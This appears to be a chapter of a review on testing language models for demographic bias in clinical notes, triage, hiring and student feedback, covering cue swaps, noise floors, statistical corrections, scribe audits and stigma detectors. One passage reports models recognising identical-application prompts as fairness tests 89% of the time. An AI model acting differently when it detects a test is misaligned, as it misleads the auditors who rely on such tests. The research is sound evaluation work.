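Generated text can't meet this condition word for word. One summary has "he" where the other has "she", and even two runs of the same prompt rarely match. Researchers therefore choose a feature they can measure and compare how often it occurs:

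P(g(T) = k | c, d_1) = P(g(T) = k | c, d_2)

T is the generated text and g is a measurement of it, such as 1 if a summary mentions help with washing and 0 if it doesn't. Rickman's counts of health words, the word comparisons in student feedback and the soft ratings of reviewing models are all choices of g. A model can pass on one feature and fail on another, and g may be biased too, like the sentiment tool that scored matched care records differently.

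### The test in six steps

A researcher who wants to run such a test has to do six things:

1. Choose cases that leave the model some room for judgement.
2. Change one cue in each case and check that nothing else has changed.
3. Generate several outputs for each version.
4. Compare the versions, recording the direction of each difference.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Judge whether the facts or the task would justify any difference that remains.

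A test's result can depend on which cases it uses. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten model configurations descriptions of patients who might have anorexia. When the symptoms met every criterion, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the symptoms were vaguer, the models diagnosed it 23.6% of the time, and the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The vague versions seem to use only three clinical texts, one for each writing style, so the size of that gap may be different in other cases.

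The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models rated the urgency of calls to the police in 15 scenarios. In the six scenarios that involved violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the caller's description of the people involved made almost no difference to the ratings. All the measured bias came from the other nine. A test that uses only clear cases can therefore miss bias, while one that uses only borderline cases can't show how often bias would affect ordinary patients.

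It is hard to change only one cue in a prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check of 9,450 test prompts in 1,890 groups. The prompts in each group should have differed only by race, but in 91% of the groups they also differed in other wording, which might explain any gap between races in those groups.

The fifth step matters because false alarms add up when a study makes many comparisons at the 5% level. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by patients' race or sex. Ten of the 216 comparisons by race were significant, when chance alone would produce about 11. Four of the 72 comparisons by sex were significant, which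 is about as many as chance would produce.

Horiuchi and colleagues chose not to correct for this, because the study was exploratory and they didn't want to hide real differences. But their counts don't support their conclusion that the models were biased. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the 216 race comparisons, that gives a threshold of about 0.0002, and the smallest probability they reported was 0.02.

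The last step requires deciding what should count as bias. Lee and colleagues assumed that race and sex should never affect urgency, because the US triage guidelines contain no rules based on them. They acknowledged that a patient's sex may sometimes justify a different decision. It is safer to list the justified differences before running the test, because almost any gap can be explained away afterwards.

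### Flips that happen by chance

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes when a researcher changes a cue. The noise floor is the share in which the answer changes when the researcher reruns the same input. Suppose a model decides whether to refer each of 1,000 patients to a specialist. Changing the patients' names flips 12% of the answers, but rerunning the same inputs flips 9%. Someone who reported only the 12% would attribute all 120 flips to the names, although about 90 would probably have happened anyway.

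The remaining three percentage points might also be due to chance. With only 200 pairs of each kind, the researcher would see 24 flips against 18, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in three even if the name had no effect.

Subtracting the noise floor doesn't give the size of the bias either. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show this for yes-or-no answers. If the model says yes with probability p for one version of a case and q for the other, the expected flip rate is

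flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the noise floors of the two versions. So the flip rate equals the average noise floor plus the square of the difference between p and q, which is tiny when the difference is small.

If the model that omits a need for help with washing from 12% of men's summaries and 18% of women's does so at those rates for every record, the average noise floor is 25.3% and the expected flip rate is 25.7%. A researcher comparing those two figures would see almost no difference, even though a woman's summary is 1.5 times as likely to omit the need. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate within the noise floor is not evidence of fairness.

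Recording the direction of each flip works better. If 120 referral decisions flip, and 60 patients gain a referral while 60 lose one, changing the name hasn't put either group at a disadvantage overall. If 80 lose a referral and 40 gain one, it has, and 120 fair coin tosses would split that unevenly less than once in a thousand tries. This comparison, known as McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version. It can still miss biases that cancel out, such as fewer referrals for women with chest pain and more for women with headaches.

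### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor of six models on 16 invented patients. Each model worked through a visit in stages, from triage to documentation, and made six yes-or-no decisions along the way, such as whether to admit the patient. The researchers ran the identical prompts ten times (six for Claude Sonnet 5) and counted how often two runs disagreed:

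| Model | Noise floor | Least stable decision |
|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | Caution about controlled drugs |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | High urgency |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | Referral |

The floor also varied by decision. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the disagreement may come from a vague question.

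Haiku gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. Its answers varied in the other 21, where the decision was close. This makes tests harder to design, because a cue is also most likely to change the answer when the decision is close.

Lowering the temperature to zero removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. On a commercial server, another model, gpt-oss-20b, still gave conflicting answers 2.3% of the time at temperature zero. A test at zero may also give the wrong result for a clinic that runs its model at a higher temperature. Taking the majority of five answers removed only 39% of the disagreement between Haiku's repeated answers.

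A pilot by the same team shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. When the researchers changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, six of 24 decisions flipped, but five of 24 flipped when the description stayed the same. They then found that some of these comparisons were invalid because they had reworded one request for the reference patient after the model declined it.

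### Two medical audits with opposite results

A team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the larger of the two audits in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models made more than 1.7 million recommendations about 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions, one with no description of the patient's background and 31 with labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "homeless".

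Omar and colleagues found large differences. The models recommended mental health assessments for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often directed Black and homeless patients to urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessment. The main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

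The other audit is *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, by Young and Matthews. It covered four races and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or signalled with a name. Study 1 tested four small open models on six cases of acute pain. Study 2 extended this to 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and added 50 clinician-written cases.

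| | Omar and colleagues | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 emergency cases | 56 pain cases |
| Versions of each patient | 32 | 8 |
| Cue | Stated label | Stated label or name |
| Decisions | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health | Pain severity, opioids |
| Outputs | Over 1.7 million | 58,080 |

None of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2 was statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, the largest gap in pain severity was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, too small to matter to a patient. Six differences were significant under a looser correction within a single model. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

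The evidence on opioids is weaker than the headline suggests. Study 1 had only six cases, so it couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid. Those six cases also account for 672 of the 1,386 comparisons in Study 2. The lowest p-value a test on six cases can produce is 2/64, or about 0.03. None of those 672 comparisons could realistically have stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons, however biased the models were, so the null result depends on the other 714.

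The audit found much larger differences between models than between patients. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%. The model Gemma 3 12B recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when run through a commercial service than when run on the researchers' own computer, although the two copies also differed in numerical precision and software.

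### How both audits can be right

The results conflict partly because the audits tested different groups. Many of Omar and colleagues' most striking results concern sexuality, income and homelessness, which Young and Matthews didn't test. Young and Matthews cite another triage audit, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority but race, language and insurance did not. Omar's and Young's teams both tested race, and both found somewhat more intervention for patients labelled Black. More intervention isn't always better care, because an unnecessary psychiatric assessment, for example, can delay the right treatment.

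The tasks also differ. Whether someone in an emergency department needs a mental health assessment is often a matter of judgement. In all 50 of the clinician's pain cases, the recommended answer was to offer an opioid at the low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to the white male patient at least 95% of the time. When a model offers an opioid to nearly every patient, its offer rates can differ little between groups. In their own earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Those figures include changes due to chance, but they are a reason not to apply the pain results to triage.

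The evidence that newer models have improved is poor. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) retested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. It was no better than GPT-4o and seemed worse on several measures. Young and Matthews's panel included models older than GPT-5, so model age alone can't explain the difference in results.

Noise doesn't explain the 2025 result either. Chance flips inflate a flip rate, but they mostly cancel out in an average over 1,000 cases. Omar and colleagues also ran 100 of their cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers can still flip often while the overall percentages stay the same, but the overall percentages are what differed between groups.

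Statistical power does matter. Young and Matthews estimated the smallest difference that a comparison would detect 80% of the time as

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n

where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. Suppose s is 0.25 for a yes-or-no decision. A test with six cases can then reliably detect a gap of 29 percentage points, a test with 50 cases a gap of 10, and a test with 1,000 cases a gap of two. A gap of five points would probably show up in an audit the size of Omar and colleagues' and be missed by one the size of Young and Matthews's.

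Differences in groups and tasks probably explain most of the conflict, and statistical power some of the rest. Running Omar and colleagues' cases and labels through the 2026 models several times would test this directly.

### One group, four cues

Changing the cue can change whether a test finds bias, even when the model, the question and the group stay the same. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled that a user was Black or white in four ways: a stated label, a first name, the dialect of the question, or an earlier conversation with someone from that group. GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered questions such as whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer was breaking the law. The study used 14.8 million prompts.

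In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, the model appeared to favour Black users under at least one cue and white users under another. A researcher using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time, and about the direction of the gender gap 23% of the time.

Many of these gaps were small. When names or earlier conversations indicated the user's race, the average answers to Black and white users were nearly the same. OLMo 2 had the largest gaps for dialect, where outcomes for Black users were at most 8% above or below those for white users. With so many prompts, a reversal can be statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

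One reason the cues disagree is that models often don't pick up the intended group. The researchers asked the models to guess the race of users whose prompts contained a cue for Black users:

| Cue | GPT-5.2 guessed Black | Llama 3.1 8B guessed Black |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated label | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| First name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

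The ranges for names cover three different lists. A null result with names may therefore mean that the model treats Black and white people alike, or that it barely detected race from the names.

A cue also carries information besides the group. Dialect changes the grammar and reading level of a question, which can affect the answer directly. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Speakers of that dialect get different answers whether or not the model infers their race, but a fix that targets the inference wouldn't help them when the dialect affects the answer directly.

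Even a single name can skew the results. In Young and Matthews's first study, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly lower for white men than for every other group. Nearly all of the gap came from low ratings for "Greg Baker", one of the two names the researchers used for white men, while ratings for the other, "Todd Walsh", were in line with those for the other groups. The difference was only about a tenth of a point, and the researchers didn't test it formally, but with one name per group they might have reported it as a racial bias.

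### A null result planned in advance

Researchers who try many analyses can find a bias by picking the one that shows it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reduced this risk by fixing their main test before collecting data. They wanted to know whether the question format could reverse the result, as it had in an earlier study of charitable aid. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

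Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and triage patients, and only the names signalled race and gender. The predicted reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The result closest to an effect was a slight advantage for Black names in job ratings, of 0.047 points on a five-point scale. This was about half the advantage in the charity study, and before correction its margin of error only just excluded zero. In hiring, further data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study, but they did not rule one out in lending or triage.

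To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of half a position as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of a tenth of a position from zero. So the study is good evidence against large effects of names but weaker evidence against small ones.

The design of the test affected the answers at least as much as the names did. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions on average, about twice the largest effect of race or gender on ranking, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. In one side test, Black names had ended up on weaker applications, so rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants. The effect vanished when the researchers compared comparable applications.

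Tests can also disagree about which model is most biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten leading models. The tests agreed that bias existed, but generally not on how the models ranked. The rankings partly agreed only for age bias, and that agreement disappeared under the study's stricter checks. If a hospital picks the model that scores best on one test, that model may do badly on another.

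### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts as short as possible. Real prompts are longer, and the extra detail can affect the results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a simple hiring test whose prompt told the model not to discriminate. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models showed little bias.

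The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the same instruction not to discriminate. These biases always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

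The instruction to be selective may affect bias because it raises the cutoff. A slight preference changes few decisions if a model invites nearly everyone, but it can change more if the model rejects most applicants, because many qualified people are then close to the cutoff. A higher cutoff wouldn't explain why a description of company culture has an effect, and Karvonen and Marks found that combinations of details could change the bias unpredictably.

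The models also responded to a college listed on an otherwise anonymous CV. Karvonen and Marks compared two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, with two mostly white ones of broadly similar standing in the same cities. Removing the applicant's name wouldn't remove that cue. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their choices, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

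For the same reason, a short test prompt may not reliably predict bias in an AI scribe. The extra text in a scribe's prompt could create a bias that did not appear in the short test, or remove one that did. Karvonen and Marks tested only hiring decisions, so how much this matters for clinical notes is unknown.

### Swapping a label is not swapping a life

Kusner's definition concerns what would have happened if the person had belonged to another group, with all the consequences that follow. Changing "woman" to "man" in a prompt changes almost none of those consequences. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept this and say their method tests whether the model responds to a piece of text, not what would have happened to a different person.

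The difference between a label swap and a full counterfactual matters most for records that people have already written. A label swap leaves a doctor's words, such as "claims" or "refused", in both versions, so it can't detect a slant that the model copies from the notes. A full counterfactual would also change the wording, for example from "claims" to "reports" if the doctor would have written that about a white patient.

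A careless swap can also produce a person who couldn't exist. If a researcher changes Marcus to Emily on a CV but leaves the degree from Morehouse, a men's college, the model may react to the contradiction.

Label swaps are still useful for a narrow purpose. They test whether the model writes something different when only the cue changes, and a developer can act on the result. Nobody knows enough about how race or sex has affected a particular patient's forty-page record to rewrite it as the full definition requires. To look for bias already in the records, researchers have to compare real records from different groups, and it is hard to find patients whose needs are alike.

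### Guarded answers to stated labels

Another objection is that stating a person's group can itself change the model's answer. Developers train models to be careful about race and sex, so "a 38-year-old Black woman" may get a more careful answer than the same patient would if her group were only implied. Hofmann and colleagues found a gap of this kind between models' answers to direct questions about African Americans and their judgements of African American dialect.

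Models can recognise obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave them four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all four applicants equal every time. But they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. The study's ranking results come from applications that varied in quality, where the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

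Young and Matthews's results partly fit the objection. All six differences that remained significant after the looser correction came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and all six favoured Black patients. The effect was weaker when prompts used names instead, as expected if the models were reacting to the word "Black". But if the explicit labels had hidden a bias against Black patients, it should have appeared with the names, and it didn't. Tonneau and colleagues' figures suggest that the models may not have recognised race from the names, so this is only moderate evidence against a hidden bias.

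Stated labels don't always make a model careful. Omar et al. and McCalla et al. both used them and still found large differences. A null result with labels is therefore hard to interpret without testing a second cue, but a clear difference doesn't require that extra test.

### From fixed choices to free text

Most of these audits asked for a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. Such answers are easy to score and compare, but they leave out most of what a clinical note or a school report contains. A model might offer the same opioid to two patients while writing that one "has severe pain" and the other "claims to have severe pain". An audit that scores only the prescription would miss this difference, even though the next doctor to see either patient would read the note.

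Some evidence suggests that a model's text can change while its decision stays the same. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the pronoun, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave different reasoning for the same diagnosis, though some of these differences may have been due to chance. A multiple-choice question would also have missed the omissions and softer wording that Rickman found in Gemma's care summaries.

Two summaries may also differ in tone without leading anyone to a different decision, so a difference in free text isn't necessarily more serious than a difference in choices. Tests of free text and tests of choices measure different things, and a tool that both writes notes and suggests treatment needs both.

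Young and Matthews collected some of the data needed for such a comparison. They asked the models for a one-sentence reason with each answer, but analysed only the scores and treatment decisions. The saved responses are public, so another team could check whether the reasons express more doubt about some patients' pain than about others', even where the prescription was the same.

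## Audits of systems in use and protocols for reviewers

An audit is a planned test for bias, done before or during a system's use, that reports results by group. Few of the tools that draft clinical notes or comment on students' work seem to have been audited. Hospitals mostly measure whether AI scribes save time. Software that screens text for stigmatising wording raises many false alarms, and most of the routines experts recommend to reviewers are untested. Laws in the United States and the European Union require some organisations to look for bias, but many drafting tools may fall outside them.

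### A model, a product and a product in use

Rickman tested how Gemma summarised care records when given a short instruction. A care provider that buys a summarising tool gets the vendor's prompt, template and settings as well as the model, and its own staff then edit the summaries. Any of these can add or remove bias.

A test of the whole product covers more. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived a strict check. The study did not look for stigmatising language or compare groups of patients, and no clinician edited the notes.

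Only studies of the product in use involve real patients and clinicians. *Ambient scribe in general practice* reports no differences by patients' age, background or education, but worse summaries for patients who switched between languages during the visit.

| What researchers tested | Example | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Rickman | The vendor's prompt and settings, and staff edits |
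| A product, with test conversations | Fox and colleagues | Real patients and staff edits |
| A product in use | *Ambient scribe in general practice* | Matched patients, so other differences may explain a gap |

Staff can also change how a tool behaves by writing their own prompts. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports 135 prompts on an internal sharing site at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, 79 of them clinical. An audit that used only the vendor's default prompt would miss any bias introduced by staff prompts.

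### What an audit needs

An auditor needs the recording or transcript, the AI draft and the signed note to tell whether the software left out a symptom or the clinician deleted it. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) points out that some tools don't store recordings and transcripts, which limits independent checks. Keeping every recording would create a privacy risk, so a hospital might keep them only for a sample of visits, with the patients' consent.

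The results must also be broken down by patient group. In six published evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics, Ekstrom found none that did this. The hospitals may have made such comparisons without publishing them. Ekstrom proposes an audit that follows the software's own steps:

1. Compare speech recognition errors by language, accent and dialect.
2. Check whether the software attributes each remark to the right speaker.
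3. Look for clinical facts and parts of the patient's story that the note omits.

Experts who don't know each patient's group would compare the notes with transcripts and with notes that clinicians wrote before they had the tool. The second comparison matters because clinicians' own notes are biased too.

Vendors could supply some of this evidence. In *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, says clinics' contracts should require regular accuracy reports broken down by race, ethnicity, language and accent. Ekstrom wants vendors to publish such figures routinely.

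A random sample often includes too few patients from small groups. If 5% of visits involve an interpreter, a sample of 1,000 notes will contain only about 50 from those visits. Suppose the scribe omits a key symptom from 12% of the other notes. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the omission rate for interpreted visits was at least about 30%. With 500 notes of each kind, it would have the same chance at a rate of about 18%. Ekstrom therefore recommends oversampling so that, where the local population allows it, at least 30% of the sampled visits are in a language other than English.

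Auditors also need a fixed standard for what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had the same model recheck suspected errors in about a fifth of their notes. It confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Two vendors' error rates may therefore differ only because their checkers applied different standards. Comparing groups within one audit avoids much of this problem, as long as the checker is equally accurate for each group.

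The audit has to be repeated after every update, but a customer may not know when one has happened. Fox and colleagues received no version number for any of the three products. Until vendors announce their updates, a hospital could run the same set of test conversations every month and look for changes.

Finally, someone must have the duty and the power to act on the results. Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribe vendors without comprehensively checking that their products limited the risk of bias, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). In tests on two simulated visits, 17 of the 20 products missed key details (*Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*). Two visits are far too few to compare groups of patients.

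The auditor recommended minimum pass marks for bias and accuracy (HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*) and formal bias testing (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). Her office checks progress after two and five years, and vendors will probably have replaced their models by then.

Evidence from users' complaints takes less work to gather. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed feedback from US clinicians and found that the most significant risks came from transcription errors about medication and treatment. But feedback will rarely reveal a bias that can be seen only across many notes.

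### Software that looks for stigmatising language

Word lists handle context badly, but a hospital can use them to decide where to look for stigmatizing language. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* describes a search of 93,107 notes in a large US public health system. Listed terms were most common in the notes of patients who had several illnesses, had an addiction or were homeless. In a pilot, the health system is replacing phrases such as "substance abuse" in its note templates. One template change can affect thousands of notes, but the search did not measure whether such changes improve care.

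Language models can take context into account, but their results depend heavily on the settings. The George Mason University detector that caught 94% of stigmatising notes did so in only one of 12 configurations. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small Llama models on 3,643 hospital notes, with and without six labelled examples in the prompt. At a temperature of 0.25, the results were:

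| Model | Examples in prompt | Stigmatising notes caught | Other notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 94.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The models often misclassified neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgemental. If one group of patients is sicker than another, such a detector could flag more stigma in the sicker group's notes even when clinicians write about both groups equally fairly.

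Training a model for the task works better. Sethi and colleagues trained Llama 3 on labelled intensive care notes, and it reached 97.2% accuracy on a test set in which half the notes were stigmatising. In another health system's records, where only 0.72% of notes were stigmatising, the model's F1 score, averaged over stigmatising and other notes, was 0.759, compared with 0.699 for a keyword search. The score for the other notes must have been close to 1, so the score for stigmatising notes was probably only a little above 0.5.

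Even an accurate detector is unreliable when stigmatising notes are rare. At a rate of 0.72%, 10,000 notes would include 72 stigmatising ones. A detector that correctly classified 98% of both stigmatising and other notes would catch about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 199 others, so nearly three in four of its flags would be wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model with examples would catch 68 and wrongly flag more than 5,200.

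However, some apparent false alarms are correct. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the trained model had flagged but that were labelled clean, and judged ten of them stigmatising. When the researchers asked the model to explain, it changed its classification of 45 of the 93.

### Software that looks for omissions

A search for bad wording can't find a missing fact, and models are poor at noticing one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave model-based checkers pairs of notes, one sound and one with a planted fault. Random guessing would score the faulty note lower half the time. Eight checkers did so 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission.

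Results improved when the researchers had a model list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions tended to miss an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Automated checkers are therefore weakest at finding the kind of fault that produces inclusion bias.

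### Prompts that list words to avoid

A developer can also try to prevent stigmatising language by telling the model which terms to avoid. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* reports that researchers asked 14 models 60 clinical questions about alcohol, drugs and liver disease. Stigmatising language appeared in 35.4% of the answers without special instructions and 6.3% with them. The hospital group describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds, but the share of answers containing such language fell by 82%.

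That is a large improvement for a simple fix, but the models were answering questions, not summarising records. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* warns that models remain sensitive to wording and use labels such as "addict" more often when the user does. A scribe or summariser may be especially likely to use these labels, because the transcript or old notes can contain them.

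*Toward safer digital sexual health communication* found that newer models still differ in how they answer questions about sexually transmitted infections, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scoring higher than GPT-5.4 for language that reduces stigma. Longer answers tended to score higher in this study, but in the 14-model study they were more likely to contain a stigmatising term. These findings can both be true because a longer answer has more room for both reassuring explanations and stigmatising terms.

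### An "Equity Monitor" for student feedback

*Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (Zhang and Luo, 2025) describes a feedback system made up of five agents, each a GPT-4o model with its own instructions. One scores a student's written reflection and explains the score. Another, the Equity Monitor, looks for biased or exclusionary wording in that explanation and suggests changes. Of the other three, one adds questions for the student, one combines the text into a short comment and one checks the comment. The paper appeared in AAAI's 2026 proceedings.

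Zhang and Luo did not test whether the Equity Monitor reduces bias. A test would need to compare comments written with and without it, ideally for identical work by students with different descriptions. They collected no data on race, sex or language background. The agent also processes one explanation at a time, so it might catch a phrase such as "girls like us" but can't detect that girls get less criticism than boys.

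The researchers checked whether the scores were equally accurate for strong and weak work. On a scale from 0 to 3, the system's scores differed from the human graders' by an average of 0.90 points for weak reflections and 0.40 for stronger ones. The 0.90 figure seems to come from only 12 reflections. A model that gave nearly everyone a fairly good mark would produce the same pattern, so the gap may be another sign of leniency.

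### Six routines for reviewers

Each of these routines addresses a different problem:

| Routine | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide identity from the model | Names and other cues | Loss of relevant facts | Tested in simulations |
| Write down one's own view first | Deference to the draft | Extra writing | Proposed |
| Check the draft against its source | Omissions and overstatement | Reading time | Partly tested |
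| Read a swapped version beside it | No second version to compare | Extra drafts and reading | Used in research, untested as a routine |
| Use a checklist | Skimming | A little time per text | Proposed |
| Have a second reader sample many texts | Patterns across texts | Staff time and data on groups | In use, effect on bias unmeasured |

Hiding identity suits peer review best, because a model rarely needs the authors' names to judge a paper, whereas a clinical model may need details such as a possible pregnancy or a family history of ovarian cancer. Removing a name also leaves dialect, writing style and details such as a college, and GPT-4o mini could still identify who wrote some anonymous papers. When Fox and colleagues gave scribes no patient record, some notes contained an invented name or sex, so a neutral code such as "Patient A" may be safer than a blank.

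Reviewers who write down their own view first have something to compare the draft with. Ekstrom suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before opening the AI draft. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that means one extra note a day. She might still defer to the AI, since people who judged faces before seeing a biased AI's answer often switched to it, but she could look back at her own version and see what she had changed. One clinician would collect too few comparisons to detect a modest gap between groups.

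Checking a text against its source is the most direct way to find an omission or an overstated result. The fact-listing method that helped models might also help people. For example, a teacher could list an essay's main faults before checking whether the comments mention each one. Nobody seems to have tested this on human reviewers. Time is the main obstacle to checking. Topaz cites a Swedish study in which clinicians reported spending 4.7 minutes on notes, but the measured editing time was 93 seconds.

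A teacher can check whether a student's name affects generated feedback by submitting the same essay under another name and comparing the comments. *Beyond Words* proposes a similar exercise for medical students, who would compare two charts, one describing a patient "with 10/10 pain" and the other a patient "stating he has 10/10 pain". One pair of generated texts proves little, because the output can vary even when the input stays the same. A school or vendor could learn far more by running hundreds of pairs, without asking every teacher to read twice as much.

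A checklist tells a tired reviewer where to look. Fox and colleagues suggest five places in an AI-drafted note:

- allergies and medicines
- physical examinations that may not have happened
- the patient's name and sex
- the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud
- plans that the note records as already done

The list covers places where errors clustered or were easy to check, but it wasn't tested to see whether clinicians who use it catch more errors. A list for bias could add checks that the note includes every need the patient raised and gives a reason wherever it says the patient "refused".

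The Ontario auditor proposed that software make doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. This is a weaker safeguard, because a doctor can tick a box without reading closely. Warnings are also unreliable, since they helped in some experiments and failed in others.

A second reader who samples texts in bulk can find patterns that no single reviewer sees, as the US public health system did with its word list. Small practices have too few notes for this, so Ekstrom proposes that specialist societies collect anonymised samples from many practices and have trained raters review them. Schools could pool comments on essays in the same way. The second reader still needs to know which group each patient or pupil belongs to, at least when analysing the results.

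### Who has to test

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing rule (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". Covered organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI for care, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. The duty falls on the hospital or clinic that uses the tool. A model that suggests a dose clearly supports a decision about care. It is less clear whether an AI scribe that only drafts notes does so, even though another doctor may rely on the note.

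A federal court narrowed the rule by striking down provisions to the extent that they covered gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services announced on 1 June 2026 that the rule's core protections remain in effect (HHS (2026)). The ruling leaves protections against discrimination by race, age and disability in place. The department's civil rights office stated in the Federal Register (2026) that it cannot enforce what the court struck down, so it can't use those provisions against a hospital whose tool treats transgender patients worse.

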